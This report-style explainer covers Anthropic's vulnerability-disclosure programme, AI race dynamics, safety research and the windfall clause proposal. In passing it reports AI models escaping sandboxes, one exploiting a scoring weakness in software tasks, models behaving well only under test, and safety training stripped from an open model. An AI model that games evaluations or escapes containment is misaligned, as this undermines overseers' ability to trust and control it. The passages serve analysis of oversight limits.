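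Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of it. The table combines Anthropic's May figures with those it published in November (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records some of the May figures.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
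| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers repaired about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the remaining reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic sent most reports without an outside check, and some will be false alarms. Maintainers may also have made repairs that Anthropic doesn't know about.

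Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. Anthropic's business customers repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a tool that runs on a publicly available model.

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, is much more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck notes that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, which may explain part of the difference from the 629 on the dashboard. It also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service, confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine. Outside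 security firms had judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that figure doesn't apply to reports that nobody has reviewed.

VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful programme would also keep the number of attacks low, and the count leaves out flaws still secret.

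Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model shows how much slow repairs can help attackers. In the earlier example, attackers found 50 of 100 flaws but could use only 5 of them, because defenders had already found and repaired 90. If the defenders had repaired only one in eight of the flaws they found, the attackers could have used about 44.

### How long does the head start last?

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at 3 to 12 months across different abilities. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

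If AISI's estimate held for Mythos Preview, open models would have caught up with it between early August and early November. By then, maintainers had fixed about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software. An unusually strong model may take longer to match, so defenders' head start could have lasted into the winter. A developer can also renew that head start by giving defenders each new model first.

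Restricting a closed model achieves much less once an open model matches it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who removed the safety training from an open Meta model for less than $200 of computing. Toh and Jain also acknowledge that open weights let outsiders audit models and adapt them to neglected languages, so they would keep weaker models open and restrict only the most capable.

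Giving defenders the model first was still probably better than releasing it to everyone in April, because attackers would then have had the same tool before most repairs existed. The advantage would have been larger if maintainers had received as much help with repairs as with finding flaws. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support toward repairs.

### Who gets left out?

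All the launch partners Anthropic named are headquartered in the United States. The company declined to name the 150 organizations it added in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders cannot fully check who benefits.

One practical reason to start with large organizations is that many other people depend on their software. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small company that installs a repaired version of Windows gets some protection without using Mythos, but not for software it wrote itself or for old equipment that nobody updates. Some launch partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, also sell security products, so early access could give them an advantage over smaller competitors.

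The October programme is open to far more people, including individual researchers who verify their identity. But even for the lowest tier, organizations must meet security requirements such as replacing certain access keys at least every seven days. These requirements make sense because a thief who took over an approved account could use it to plan attacks, but they may also exclude a small water company with no security staff, which needs help more than most. Anthropic has a separate programme worth up to $15 million for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*.

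Favouring some countries over others could also make a protective technology more threatening. Nielsen points out that a vaccine can become a weapon if its owner denies it to another group. Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier together with the US government, and it has discussed both the offensive and defensive abilities of Mythos Preview with US officials. A rival government might reasonably conclude that it needs a similar model, which would intensify the AI race.

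Toh and Jain want independent bodies, rather than developers, to set the rules for access. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent organization might eventually be the best choice to run large security projects of this kind. An American body would do little to reassure China, but fixes are much easier to share than the model. When a maintainer fixes a flaw in open-source software, users in every country can install the new version.

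### Does safety research also speed up the race?

Training a model to do what people ask can make it safer, but it also makes the model easier to sell. In 2022, OpenAI researchers used human feedback to train InstructGPT. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, even when InstructGPT was less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. Safety researchers had helped develop this method, and critics argue that it made ChatGPT possible and so intensified the AI race. Christiano, one of the method's developers, argued in 2023 that it was a necessary step towards work on harder safety problems, and that companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful.

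Better safeguards can also let a developer release a more capable model. In early June 2026, Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to the public. Later that month it released Fable 5, with filters for dangerous requests. In November it reported two improvements in Mythos 5.2 that a customer might want: the model was better at finding flaws and less likely to escape from its test environment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

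Bengio and colleagues think doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents are a leading obstacle to their use. They see this as a reason for companies to fund safety research, since making agents more reliable and secure would encourage adoption as well as prevent harm. But wider adoption also brings in revenue that companies can spend on more capable models.

Safety research can still reduce risk despite a side effect of this kind. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a ten-year gap with a total risk of 18%, the research brings the protection forward by four years and the danger by one. The gap shrinks to seven years, and the risk falls to about 13%. If the research brought both forward by the same amount, the gap would stay the same, and governments would have less time to prepare.

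Safety projects differ in how much they also add to a model's commercial value. Some methods keep information about weapons out of a model's training data or permanently remove dangerous knowledge from an open model, which protects people without making the model much more useful to ordinary customers. Tests that detect whether a model is hiding its abilities are similar. Work that makes a model generally more helpful or accurate adds much more commercial value.

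*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that models' scores on many safety tests rise with their general ability. Developers will probably raise those scores anyway as they make models more capable, so a public funder can do more good by supporting other work.

Safety research also helps only if developers use it. Nielsen notes that a few years after the best AI systems are built, a small team can often outperform them, and that team may not share the original developers' values. This is a reason to publish safety methods widely. Bengio and colleagues think companies and countries can often share such research without losing much competitive advantage.

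### Can AI do the safety research?

If AI speeds up research on making models more capable, safety research may fall behind unless AI speeds it up too. Researchers have begun to try this. In August 2026, for example, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI systems work on ten alignment failures, cases where a model does something its developers did not intend.

Checking the results may be harder than producing them. An AI system can propose a change to another model's training, run the experiment and measure whether the bad behaviour becomes less common. But the model might only have learned to behave well in the test. The system doing the research might also exploit a weakness in the scoring, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's software tasks. A convincing trial would use tests that the system had never seen, and people would check whether the fix had made the model worse in other ways.

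Project Glasswing has already faced a simpler version of this problem. By November, outside firms had reviewed only about 17% of the possible software flaws Anthropic's models had found. An engineer can usually confirm a software flaw by triggering it, but there is no equally direct way to confirm that a model is honest.

Developers use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that people may struggle to understand and verify this oversight. If the overseeing model shares a fault with the model it checks, it may miss that fault however many checks it runs.

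### Protection outside the model

Some defences work whichever AI model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. A water company can require a second proof of identity at login, so that a stolen password is not enough to get in, and keep detailed records that help staff detect intruders. These measures help even before anyone has repaired a software flaw. In the longer term, programmers can use AI to rewrite old software in languages that prevent some common kinds of flaw.

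Companies that make DNA to order can check each request for dangerous sequences. This could stop an attacker who has instructions from an AI model but still needs the material. Bengio and colleagues want such screening worldwide, since an attacker can otherwise order from a supplier that doesn't check.

Vaccines would limit the damage if an attacker succeeded. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, sought $3.5 billion for 2022 to 2026, partly so that the world could produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. A faster vaccine would be just as useful against a virus made with AI's help, though the fund set this goal for other reasons.

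AI companies' defensive programmes are much smaller. Besides the Glasswing credits, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organizations and set up a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, also in credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Adding the money for state and local governments brings the total to as much as $154 million. Bengio and colleagues expected total AI investment in 2026 to exceed the yearly output of one of the world's 30 largest economies, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars. If that investment were $400 billion, Anthropic's commitments would equal about $4 for every $10,000 invested.

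That comparison is between one company's programmes and a whole industry's investment, and it leaves out what companies spend on their own security. But at least $135 million of the $154 million is credit for using Anthropic's models, which does little to relieve the shortage of people to review and repair flaws. If a skilled maintainer costs $200,000 a year, the $4 million in donations would pay for 20 of them for one year, while Anthropic had reported flaws in 680 projects.

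Governments can also pay directly for repairs. The US military research agency DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes in its AI Cyber Challenge for systems that could find and fix software flaws. In the August 2025 final, the competing systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. Planted flaws may be easier to find and fix than real ones, and maintainers would still have to check each repair before releasing it.

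## How would a windfall clause work?

Protective technologies can make AI less dangerous without changing who gets rich from it. A windfall clause addresses how that wealth is distributed by committing companies in advance to give away part of any extreme profits.

The proposal grew out of the common good principle, which Bostrom set out in *Superintelligence*. The principle holds that people should build superintelligence only if it benefits all of humanity and serves ethical ideals that most people share. Everyone should get some of the gains because everyone would be exposed to the risks. Many AI companies had endorsed similar ideals by 2020, but O'Keefe and colleagues saw few proposals for turning them into legal commitments.

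### Why promise in advance?

O'Keefe and colleagues want the clause in force before any company has a serious prospect of profits on this scale. While nobody knows which company will earn them, the expected cost of signing is low. A company that already expected trillions of dollars would probably refuse.

Once a company had earned the windfall, it could also spend some of it fighting new taxes, while people who had lost their jobs to AI grew resentful. O'Keefe and colleagues expect better decisions if the bargaining happens earlier, while conditions are calm. They also cite research in which people pledged more to charity before knowing whether they would win money than they gave after winning it. That research was about individuals, but individuals also make companies' decisions.

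The drawback is that the parties have to choose rates before they have seen the economy those rates will apply to. A government that taxed the profits afterwards would know much more about what people needed.

### How much would a signatory owe?

The windfall function is the formula that sets the payment. O'Keefe and colleagues offer one only as an illustration. It compares a company's yearly profits, before income tax, with gross world product.

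| Part of the company's profits, as a share of gross world product | Amount owed on that part |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket. Take a company whose profits equal 2% of world product. It owes nothing on the first 0.1%, a 1% share of the next 0.9% (0.009% of world product), and a 20% share of the last 1% (0.2% of world product). The total is 0.209% of world product, or about 10% of the company's profits.

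The other worked example is set in 2060. A company earns $5 trillion from AI in a world economy of $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

| Part of the profits | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Next $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| Last $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| **Total: $5,000 billion** | | **$488.12 billion** |

This is more than the $428 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2018. But the $268 trillion comes from an OECD forecast that may not allow for advanced AI. If AI made the world economy twice as large, the same $5 trillion would be 0.93% of it, and the company would owe about $45 billion, less than a tenth as much. O'Keefe and colleagues tied payments to the size of the economy because a profit that looks like a windfall today might be ordinary in a much richer world. As a result, AI could earn a company trillions and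 also raise the threshold it has to cross.

The payment also depends heavily on how many companies share the profits. One company with profits of 3% of world product would owe 0.409% of world product. Three companies with 1% each would together owe 0.027%, about a fifteenth as much on the same total profits. The function suits a world with one dominant company and would collect little if AI made a handful of companies very rich.

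### What would today's companies owe?

O'Keefe and colleagues found that only the oil company Saudi Aramco made profits above 0.1% of world product in 2018. Its $111 billion was about 0.13%, so it would have owed roughly $250 million. Apple's profits were 0.06% of world product, and the researchers found no company in history that had reached 1%. The function counts profits before tax, but the figures they used appear to be after tax, which would understate both companies' shares.

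Gross world product is now roughly $125 trillion, so the first threshold is about $125 billion a year. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has almost certainly crossed it. The company made $65.3 billion after tax in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). In the same quarter a year earlier, when its revenue was half as large, it made $31.9 billion (NVIDIA, 2025). Even if it made only that much in each of the three quarters in between, its profit for the latest four quarters would be about $161 billion. Nvidia would owe nothing only if gross world product were above $161 trillion.

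The likely payment is still small. In late 2025, NVIDIA expected a tax rate of about 17%. At that rate, its latest quarterly profit would be about $79 billion before tax, or $315 billion over four such quarters.

| Company | Yearly profit assumed | Share of world product | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, if four quarters matched the latest | $315 billion | 0.25% | $1.9 billion |
| OpenAI, if all its revenue were profit | $70 billion | 0.06% | $0 |
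| Anthropic, if all its revenue were profit | $65 billion | 0.05% | $0 |

Nvidia would owe about 0.6% of its profits. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in that quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), or almost 15 times what it would owe for a whole year. To reach the 20% bracket, it would need to earn more than $1.25 trillion a year, about four times its current pace.

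The figure for OpenAI comes from Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), and the one for Anthropic, as of the end of July, comes from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Both are estimates of a year's revenue at the current pace, and both companies are growing quickly. But the function is based on what a company earns over a whole year. Even if Anthropic had earned revenue at its July pace since January, it would need to more than triple that pace for the rest of the year to reach $125 billion in revenue, and it also has very large costs.

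O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind a clause signed by companies that build or use AI systems capable of producing a windfall. So far, the largest profits have gone to Nvidia, which sells chips to those companies. A clause that only frontier developers signed would miss those profits.

### What makes a good formula?

O'Keefe and colleagues judge a windfall function by six aims.

| Aim | What it means | How the example tries to meet it |
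|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Outsiders can easily check what a signatory owes | Four simple brackets |
| Scale-sensitivity | Payments depend on the size of the world economy | Thresholds are shares of gross world product |
| Adequacy | Payments are large enough to help with the problems that AI causes | Rates of 20% and 50% on the largest profits |
| Pre-windfall commitment | Small payments begin before the windfall | A rate of 1% from 0.1% of world product |
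| Incentive alignment | A company always keeps more if it earns more | Higher rates apply only to additional profits |
| Competitiveness | Signatories can still invest and keep up with rivals | Large payments fall only on companies that are already extremely successful |

The early payments would give the people who distribute the money time to set up their procedures while the sums are relatively small. They would also make it harder for a company to claim later that it never meant to be bound. The 1% rate is about what a typical Fortune 500 company already gave to charity. At its current profits, Nvidia would pay nearly $2 billion a year.

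Brackets ensure that a company always gains by earning more. A cruder rule might take 20% of all profits as soon as they passed 1% of world product. In today's economy, a company with profits of exactly $1.25 trillion would then owe nothing, but one more dollar of profit would cost it $250 billion, compared with 20 cents under the bracket system. It would have to earn more than $1.56 trillion to be better off than if it had stopped at the threshold. Executives near the line would have a strong reason to hide profits or waste money.

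Adequacy and competitiveness conflict. A US company also owes federal tax at 21%, so the clause and the tax together could take up to 41 cents of each additional dollar of profit above 1% of world product, and up to 71 cents above 10%. O'Keefe and colleagues think a company that large could still afford to invest heavily. They doubt that any company's profits will ever pass 10%, because with a profit margin of 20% it would need half of all the revenue in the world.

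### Other ways to set the payment

The simplest change would be to adjust the rates and thresholds, or to replace the brackets with a smooth curve. A curve would avoid sudden changes in the rate, but fewer people could check the result. The parties could also set lower rates for companies that look most likely to win at the time of signing, because those companies have a higher expected cost. This might persuade the leaders to join, but the companies most likely to owe money would then pay the lowest rates.

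Profits are also easy to manipulate. A company can reduce them by buying things it doesn't need, and even sensible investment can make them look small for years. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore see promise in basing payments on market value, the total price of a company's shares. Executives can't easily push this down without angering shareholders. But investors often value a company for profits they expect much later, so the company could owe a large payment in a year when it made no profit.

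A signatory could also pay in shares. Suppose a company has 900 million shares and promises that, if its profits pass a set level, it will create 100 million more for a charity. The charity would then own a tenth of the company and receive a tenth of any later dividends. The company could do this with contingent convertible bonds, which here would turn into shares only after a windfall. It would not have to find a large sum of cash at once. It could still attract investors by selling new shares with a stronger claim on profits, although each sale would make the charity's shares worth less.

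Another variant limits what each investor can receive. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in 2019, its first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion. Profits above the caps would go to OpenAI's non-profit parent. OpenAI dropped the caps when it restructured in 2025. A cap limits the gains of the few people who make a fortune, whereas the windfall function also takes money from pension funds that bought shares late at a high price. But shareholders who have reached their cap can receive no further dividends, however much the company earns.

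Taxes complicate all these versions. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that a well-designed and widely accepted global tax should replace payments under the clause, so that a company doesn't pay twice. They would not let a badly designed national tax do the same. Since nobody can write that distinction into a contract in advance, they suggest that an independent body could later decide whether a tax qualifies.

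### Who would get the money?

A national scheme would be easier to run and would give each recipient more. If a country of 350 million people shared the $488 billion from the 2060 example equally, each would get about $1,400 a year. Shared among ten billion people worldwide, it would come to about $49 each. But $49 is more than three weeks' income for someone living on $2 a day, and the problems that O'Keefe and colleagues want to address are global. AI could, for example, eliminate the low-wage manufacturing jobs that have helped poor countries develop. They therefore treat worldwide distribution as the sensible starting point, while accepting that politics might prevent it.

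*Democratising AI* (2023), a paper on ways to share control of AI and its benefits, gives another reason to distribute the profits widely. Generative AI gets much of its value from centuries of human writing and other creative work, so sharing the profits would partly compensate the people whose work made the models possible. By that reasoning, people have a claim to a share even if AI never threatens their jobs. The argument doesn't settle how much each person should get, because a model's value is hard to trace to particular authors.

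O'Keefe and colleagues want whoever distributes the money to use it effectively, answer for their decisions, be accepted by the public and keep the companies willing to take part. These goals can conflict. GiveWell, which compares charities, has found that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than giving people cash. A fund that followed this evidence might spend almost everything in the poorest countries, and people elsewhere might stop supporting it. The fund could compromise by guaranteeing each country a minimum amount based on its population.

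They sketch three possible arrangements and say that a real one might combine them.

| | Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund | Windfall Trust | AI for Good Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Experts in fields such as public health and economics | Trustees | A board of governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives |
| Who receives the money | The most cost-effective projects | Everyone alive, or every adult, as equal beneficiaries | Teams that use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals |
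| Main safeguard | Several managers must approve each grant | Beneficiaries can take the trustees to court | The board can pay only the teams |
| What the company gains | Credit for successful projects | Goodwill, and perhaps an offer to buy the company or its assets | A chance to show that AI helps people |

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would probably do the most good per dollar, but it would give a small group of experts control over an enormous sum. O'Keefe and colleagues propose many protections against corruption. Managers would live in different countries, vote anonymously and be unable to approve grants that mainly benefit their own country. The fund could also limit how much any country receives, so a government that corrupted one manager could not take very much.

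Someone must also be able to sue managers who misuse the money. In the United States, usually only a state's attorney general can sue a charity's managers for this, and they often have little reason to. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a solution from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, in which the charity's founding documents give an outside party the right to monitor the managers and sue them.

The Windfall Trust leaves less to experts' judgement and would be easier for the public to understand, but it would be harder to put into practice. The trustees would have to identify and pay billions of people, including some without bank accounts or identity documents, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not settle how to run a trust of that size. They suggest setting up several trusts in different countries, so that money could stop flowing to any trust that a government seized.

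The AI for Good Fund would organize its teams by field, such as health or infrastructure, because separate teams for hunger, poverty and disease would duplicate one another's work. The teams could pay for computing power, data, researchers and access to AI systems, so some of the money might go back to the company that gave it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company could instead provide its services as part of what it owes, but only when a team asks for them. A fund that must use or address AI may also overlook cheaper solutions, such as mosquito nets.

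The three plans also give the public different amounts of influence. Voters would choose some members of the AI for Good Fund's board, and beneficiaries could sue the Windfall Trust's trustees, but the experts at the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would answer mainly to other experts. None of the plans gives the public a say in how the company uses its AI. O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately don't address that question, so a signatory could meet all its obligations and still have great power over everyone else.

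### Has anyone done this before?

Companies have often promised to give away part of their profits. In the 1960s and 1970s, members of an informal "5 percent club" of leading US companies donated 5% of their pre-tax profits. Before going public in 2004, Google said it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to a foundation, and it followed through the next year. The food company Newman's Own gives all its profits to the charitable foundation that owns it. These commitments apply to ordinary profits, whereas under a windfall clause a company would owe little or nothing until its profits were extraordinary, and then far more than 1% or 5%.

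Norway's oil fund is closer in scale. It held more than $1 trillion when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, and it invests the country's oil wealth for present and future generations. But the fund belongs to the state and benefits Norway's citizens, and it receives money even when profits are not extreme.

A windfall clause signed before the profits arrive could give the people it is meant to help a right to the money. People in the Belgian Congo had no such right when the mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. By 1946 the company feared criticism and nationalization, so it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money to pay for social welfare in the colony. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. Such secrecy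 would be harder today, because companies listed on a stock exchange publish their profits.

Wealthy individuals have made similar promises. Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge, which Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett launched, promise to give away more than half of their fortunes, but the pledge isn't binding. Entrepreneurs who join the Founders Pledge make a binding commitment to donate a percentage of whatever they make when they sell their shares. Like a company that signs a windfall clause, they often commit before they know whether there will be anything to give, but the pledge binds a person instead of a company, and each founder chooses the percentage.

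The closest legal parallel is also called a "windfall clause" and appears in some American contracts under which a local government helps pay for a sports team's arena. It gives the public a benefit if the owner later sells the team for a very large profit. Both sides agree to this before anyone knows whether such a sale will happen. But the owner gets an arena in return, and only the local public benefits. AI companies have also gained from public spending on basic research and on educating engineers, but governments did not ask them to sign anything in exchange.

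## Would a company sign a windfall clause, and could it be held to it?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company can afford to sign because it will probably never owe much, and any large payment would be decades away. In their example, a company earning $5 trillion a year in 2060 owes $488.12 billion of it. To test their argument, they suppose that in 2019 a company had a 1% chance of reaching such profits by 2060, after which it would owe the same amount every year forever, and that otherwise it would owe nothing.

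A payment due in 2060 costs a company less than the same payment today, because the company can invest the money in the meantime. O'Keefe and colleagues discount future payments at 10% a year, roughly the return that investors demand from internet software firms. They multiply each payment by 0.9 for every year of waiting, so the first one, 41 years away, counts at 0.9<sup>41</sup>, or 1.3% of its face value. Discounted this way, the payments total $64.9 billion, and a 1% chance of owing them has an expected cost of $649 million.

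Multiplying by 0.9 for each year discounts the future a little too heavily. A dollar invested at 10% grows to $1.10 in a year, so the standard method divides by 1.1, which is the same as multiplying by about 0.909. With this method, the first payment, discounted over 41 years, counts at 2.0% of its face value, and the expected cost is about $1.08 billion.

A large company could afford either figure. O'Keefe and colleagues compare theirs with the $447 million that the drug company Gilead Sciences gave away in 2015, more than any other company that year. This comparison makes the clause look more expensive than it is, because Gilead's figure covers one year and theirs covers all future years. At a 10% discount rate, a cost of $1.08 billion spread evenly over all future years is about $108 million a year.

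The result depends heavily on how likely the windfall is and how soon it might come. The table uses the standard method throughout.

| Chance of the windfall | First payment | Expected cost today |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | In 41 years | $1.08 billion |
| 10% | In 41 years | $10.8 billion |
| 1% | In 10 years | $20.7 billion |
| 10% | In 10 years | $207 billion |

A company with a 10% chance of a windfall in ten years would take on a cost about 190 times that of the company in the original example. With a discount rate of 5% instead of 10%, even the cost in the top row would be nearly $14 billion.

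In every row, the clause takes about a tenth of what the windfall would be worth, because $488 billion is about a tenth of $5 trillion. A company facing an expected cost of $207 billion would also be expecting profits worth about $2.1 trillion today. Signing would not ruin it, but the cost would go well beyond ordinary corporate charity. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that "the clock is ticking" and point out that a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon. That might reassure politicians who fear an AI giant, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping to receive money under the clause.

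### What the company gets in return

Signing might make it easier for a company to hire AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. Customers might also think better of the company, and governments might be less inclined to seize its assets or tax it heavily. If a windfall would otherwise be heavily taxed, payments under the clause might replace some of those taxes. The company would also start to gain goodwill on the day it signed, long before it made any large payment.

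These benefits could plausibly cover a cost of $1 billion, but probably not $207 billion. Suppose a developer spent $10 billion a year on wages and a windfall clause cut that by 38%. The saving would be $3.8 billion a year, which is worth about $38 billion if it lasts forever. The true effect would almost certainly be smaller, since one clause would not turn a poor reputation into a strong one.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a windfall clause can cost a company little and still be worth a lot to the public. Their reason is that shareholders discount distant payments steeply, while the public has no reason to care so much less about a lasting concentration of power just because it begins in 2060. They add that people may worry less about AI as soon as companies sign, provided they believe the companies will pay.

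### May directors promise the money?

Directors manage a company on behalf of its shareholders, who might sue them for promising to give its profits away. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware law because more major American companies are incorporated there than in any other state.

Delaware's courts generally follow the business judgement rule, under which they don't second-guess a decision if the directors were well informed, had no personal stake in it and rationally believed that it served the company. A gift to charity can qualify because goodwill helps the business, even if nobody can measure the benefit. But the gift must also be "reasonable", and the courts treat the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide.

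The payment in the 2060 example would be 9.8% of the company's profits, just within that guide. If the company earned $10 trillion instead of $5 trillion, it would owe 14.9%, well outside it.

*Sullivan v. Hammer* (1990) suggests that Delaware's courts would tolerate some excess. Shareholders had objected to a company's gift to a museum that would house its chief executive's personal art collection. One side valued the gift at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The court approved it as "within the range of reasonableness" without deciding which figure was right, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. This is encouraging for a windfall clause, since a fund for humanity is easier to defend than a museum for the chief executive's art. But the court was approving a settlement without a trial, and the case concerned a single gift rather than a promise that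 could cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

O'Keefe and colleagues rely more on the principle that courts should judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a small start-up, but in 2005 nobody knew what the options would be worth. By the same reasoning, a court should compare the benefits of a windfall clause with its expected cost at signing, even if the eventual bill is enormous.

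The same principle counts against directors who wait. If a windfall is close, the expected cost at signing is huge, and they can't argue that it looked small. O'Keefe and colleagues say that merely agreeing to a clause would not breach directors' duties "unless windfall profits were imminent", but they don't define "imminent". Directors who signed at an expected cost of $207 billion would at least need much stronger evidence of the benefits than directors who signed at $1 billion.

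Changing what the directors are supposed to pursue may be a way around this. The Delaware courts explained in a 2023 opinion that a company's founders can use a purpose clause in its charter to orient the directors' duties. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, according to Semafor's *OpenAI completes restructure as for-profit company* (2025), so they already have purposes besides profit. Such a company could probably defend a costly promise more easily if the promise served the purpose in its charter, though no court has tested this with a windfall clause.

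Chinese law may be more favorable to a windfall clause. It includes a provision that companies should "bear social responsibilities", although this is an aspiration that courts do not enforce. It also allows tax deductions for gifts of up to 12% of profits. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that they are not experts on Chinese law.

### Is the promise binding?

In many legal systems, a promise to make a gift is harder to enforce than a contract in which each side gets something. The simplest solution is to make the clause such a contract. The body that distributes the money could promise in return to set up programmes and publicize the company's generosity.

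American courts also often enforce promises to charities even when the charity gives nothing in return. A standard guide to contract law uses the example of someone who promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two. The estate owes the rest, because the university continued its fundraising campaign in reliance on the promise. California and New York require evidence that somebody acted on such a promise. Setting up an organization to receive the windfall or persuading other companies to sign should be enough.

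Shareholders would generally have three years from signing to challenge a windfall clause. In *Kahn v. Seaboard Corp.*, a shareholder sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986, arguing that the company committed a new wrong each time it carried out the contract, but the court rejected that argument. A company that signed long before its windfall would therefore be fairly safe from a late challenge. If the windfall arrived within three years of signing, however, shareholders could sue after seeing how much the company owed.

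Even a timely lawsuit might not stop the payments. Before blocking a contract, a Delaware court considers the harm to innocent outsiders with rights under it, and O'Keefe and colleagues think a court would be very unlikely to take those rights away from a charity. The court did make an exception in the takeover of the cosmetics company Revlon, when it overrode a bidder's contractual rights. But that bidder had helped to shut out a rival, while a charity that only accepted a promise would have done nothing wrong.

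### How might a signatory escape?

A company could try to move its profits into other companies that its shareholders also own. Splitting $5 trillion equally among four subsidiaries would cut the total payment from $488 billion to about $39 billion if the clause assessed each one separately. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by binding the parent company and combining the profits of all its subsidiaries worldwide. A company could not legally empty its accounts by paying dividends first, because it must subtract what it owes before calculating how much it can distribute.

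Selling the technology to a company that has not signed is harder to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit. Suppose an AI system will earn $3 trillion and the clause will take $2 trillion of it. If the company sells the system for less than $3 trillion, the clause takes its share of the smaller sum, and shareholders end up with less than if the company had kept the system.

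This reply works when everyone can see that the system will produce a windfall, but not when the technology is sold early. A 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 is worth about $11 billion today. A signatory could sell the technology for that amount and owe nothing, because $11 billion is far below the level at which payments begin. If the technology then succeeded, a buyer that had not signed would owe nothing either. Both companies would gain at the charity's expense. The clause could require any buyer to sign too, but it could not stop researchers from leaving with what they know.

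Investors may also prefer companies that have not signed, since those companies can offer them the whole windfall. If so, the clause would handicap the more public-spirited developers. O'Keefe and colleagues' best answer is to pay the charity in shares, which would still let the company attract new investors. They admit that if a clause unavoidably gave investors bad incentives, it might not be worth pursuing.

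O'Keefe and colleagues give their least satisfying reply to the objection that a signatory could become too powerful to sue. A company with trillions of dollars could hire the best lawyers, bribe or threaten officials, and use its own AI to find loopholes. The contract could require the company to pay the charity's legal fees and give the charity access to any AI that would help in court, and it could name courts with a wide reach and a good record of enforcement. These terms would help only if the company still obeyed judges, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that no contract can solve the problem of a company that doesn't.

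### Would signing make the race safer?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, the company with the highest value of skill minus safety wins the race, and the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a company minds losing, on a scale from 0 to 1.

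Before the race, each company decides whether to sign, and the clause takes effect only if all of them do, so none has to fear being the only signatory. The winner then gives a share of the prize, *w*, to good causes. Companies may dislike these causes to some degree, *d*. When *d* is 0, they value donating the money as much as keeping it, and when *d* is 1, the donated money is worth nothing to them, as if a disaster had destroyed it.

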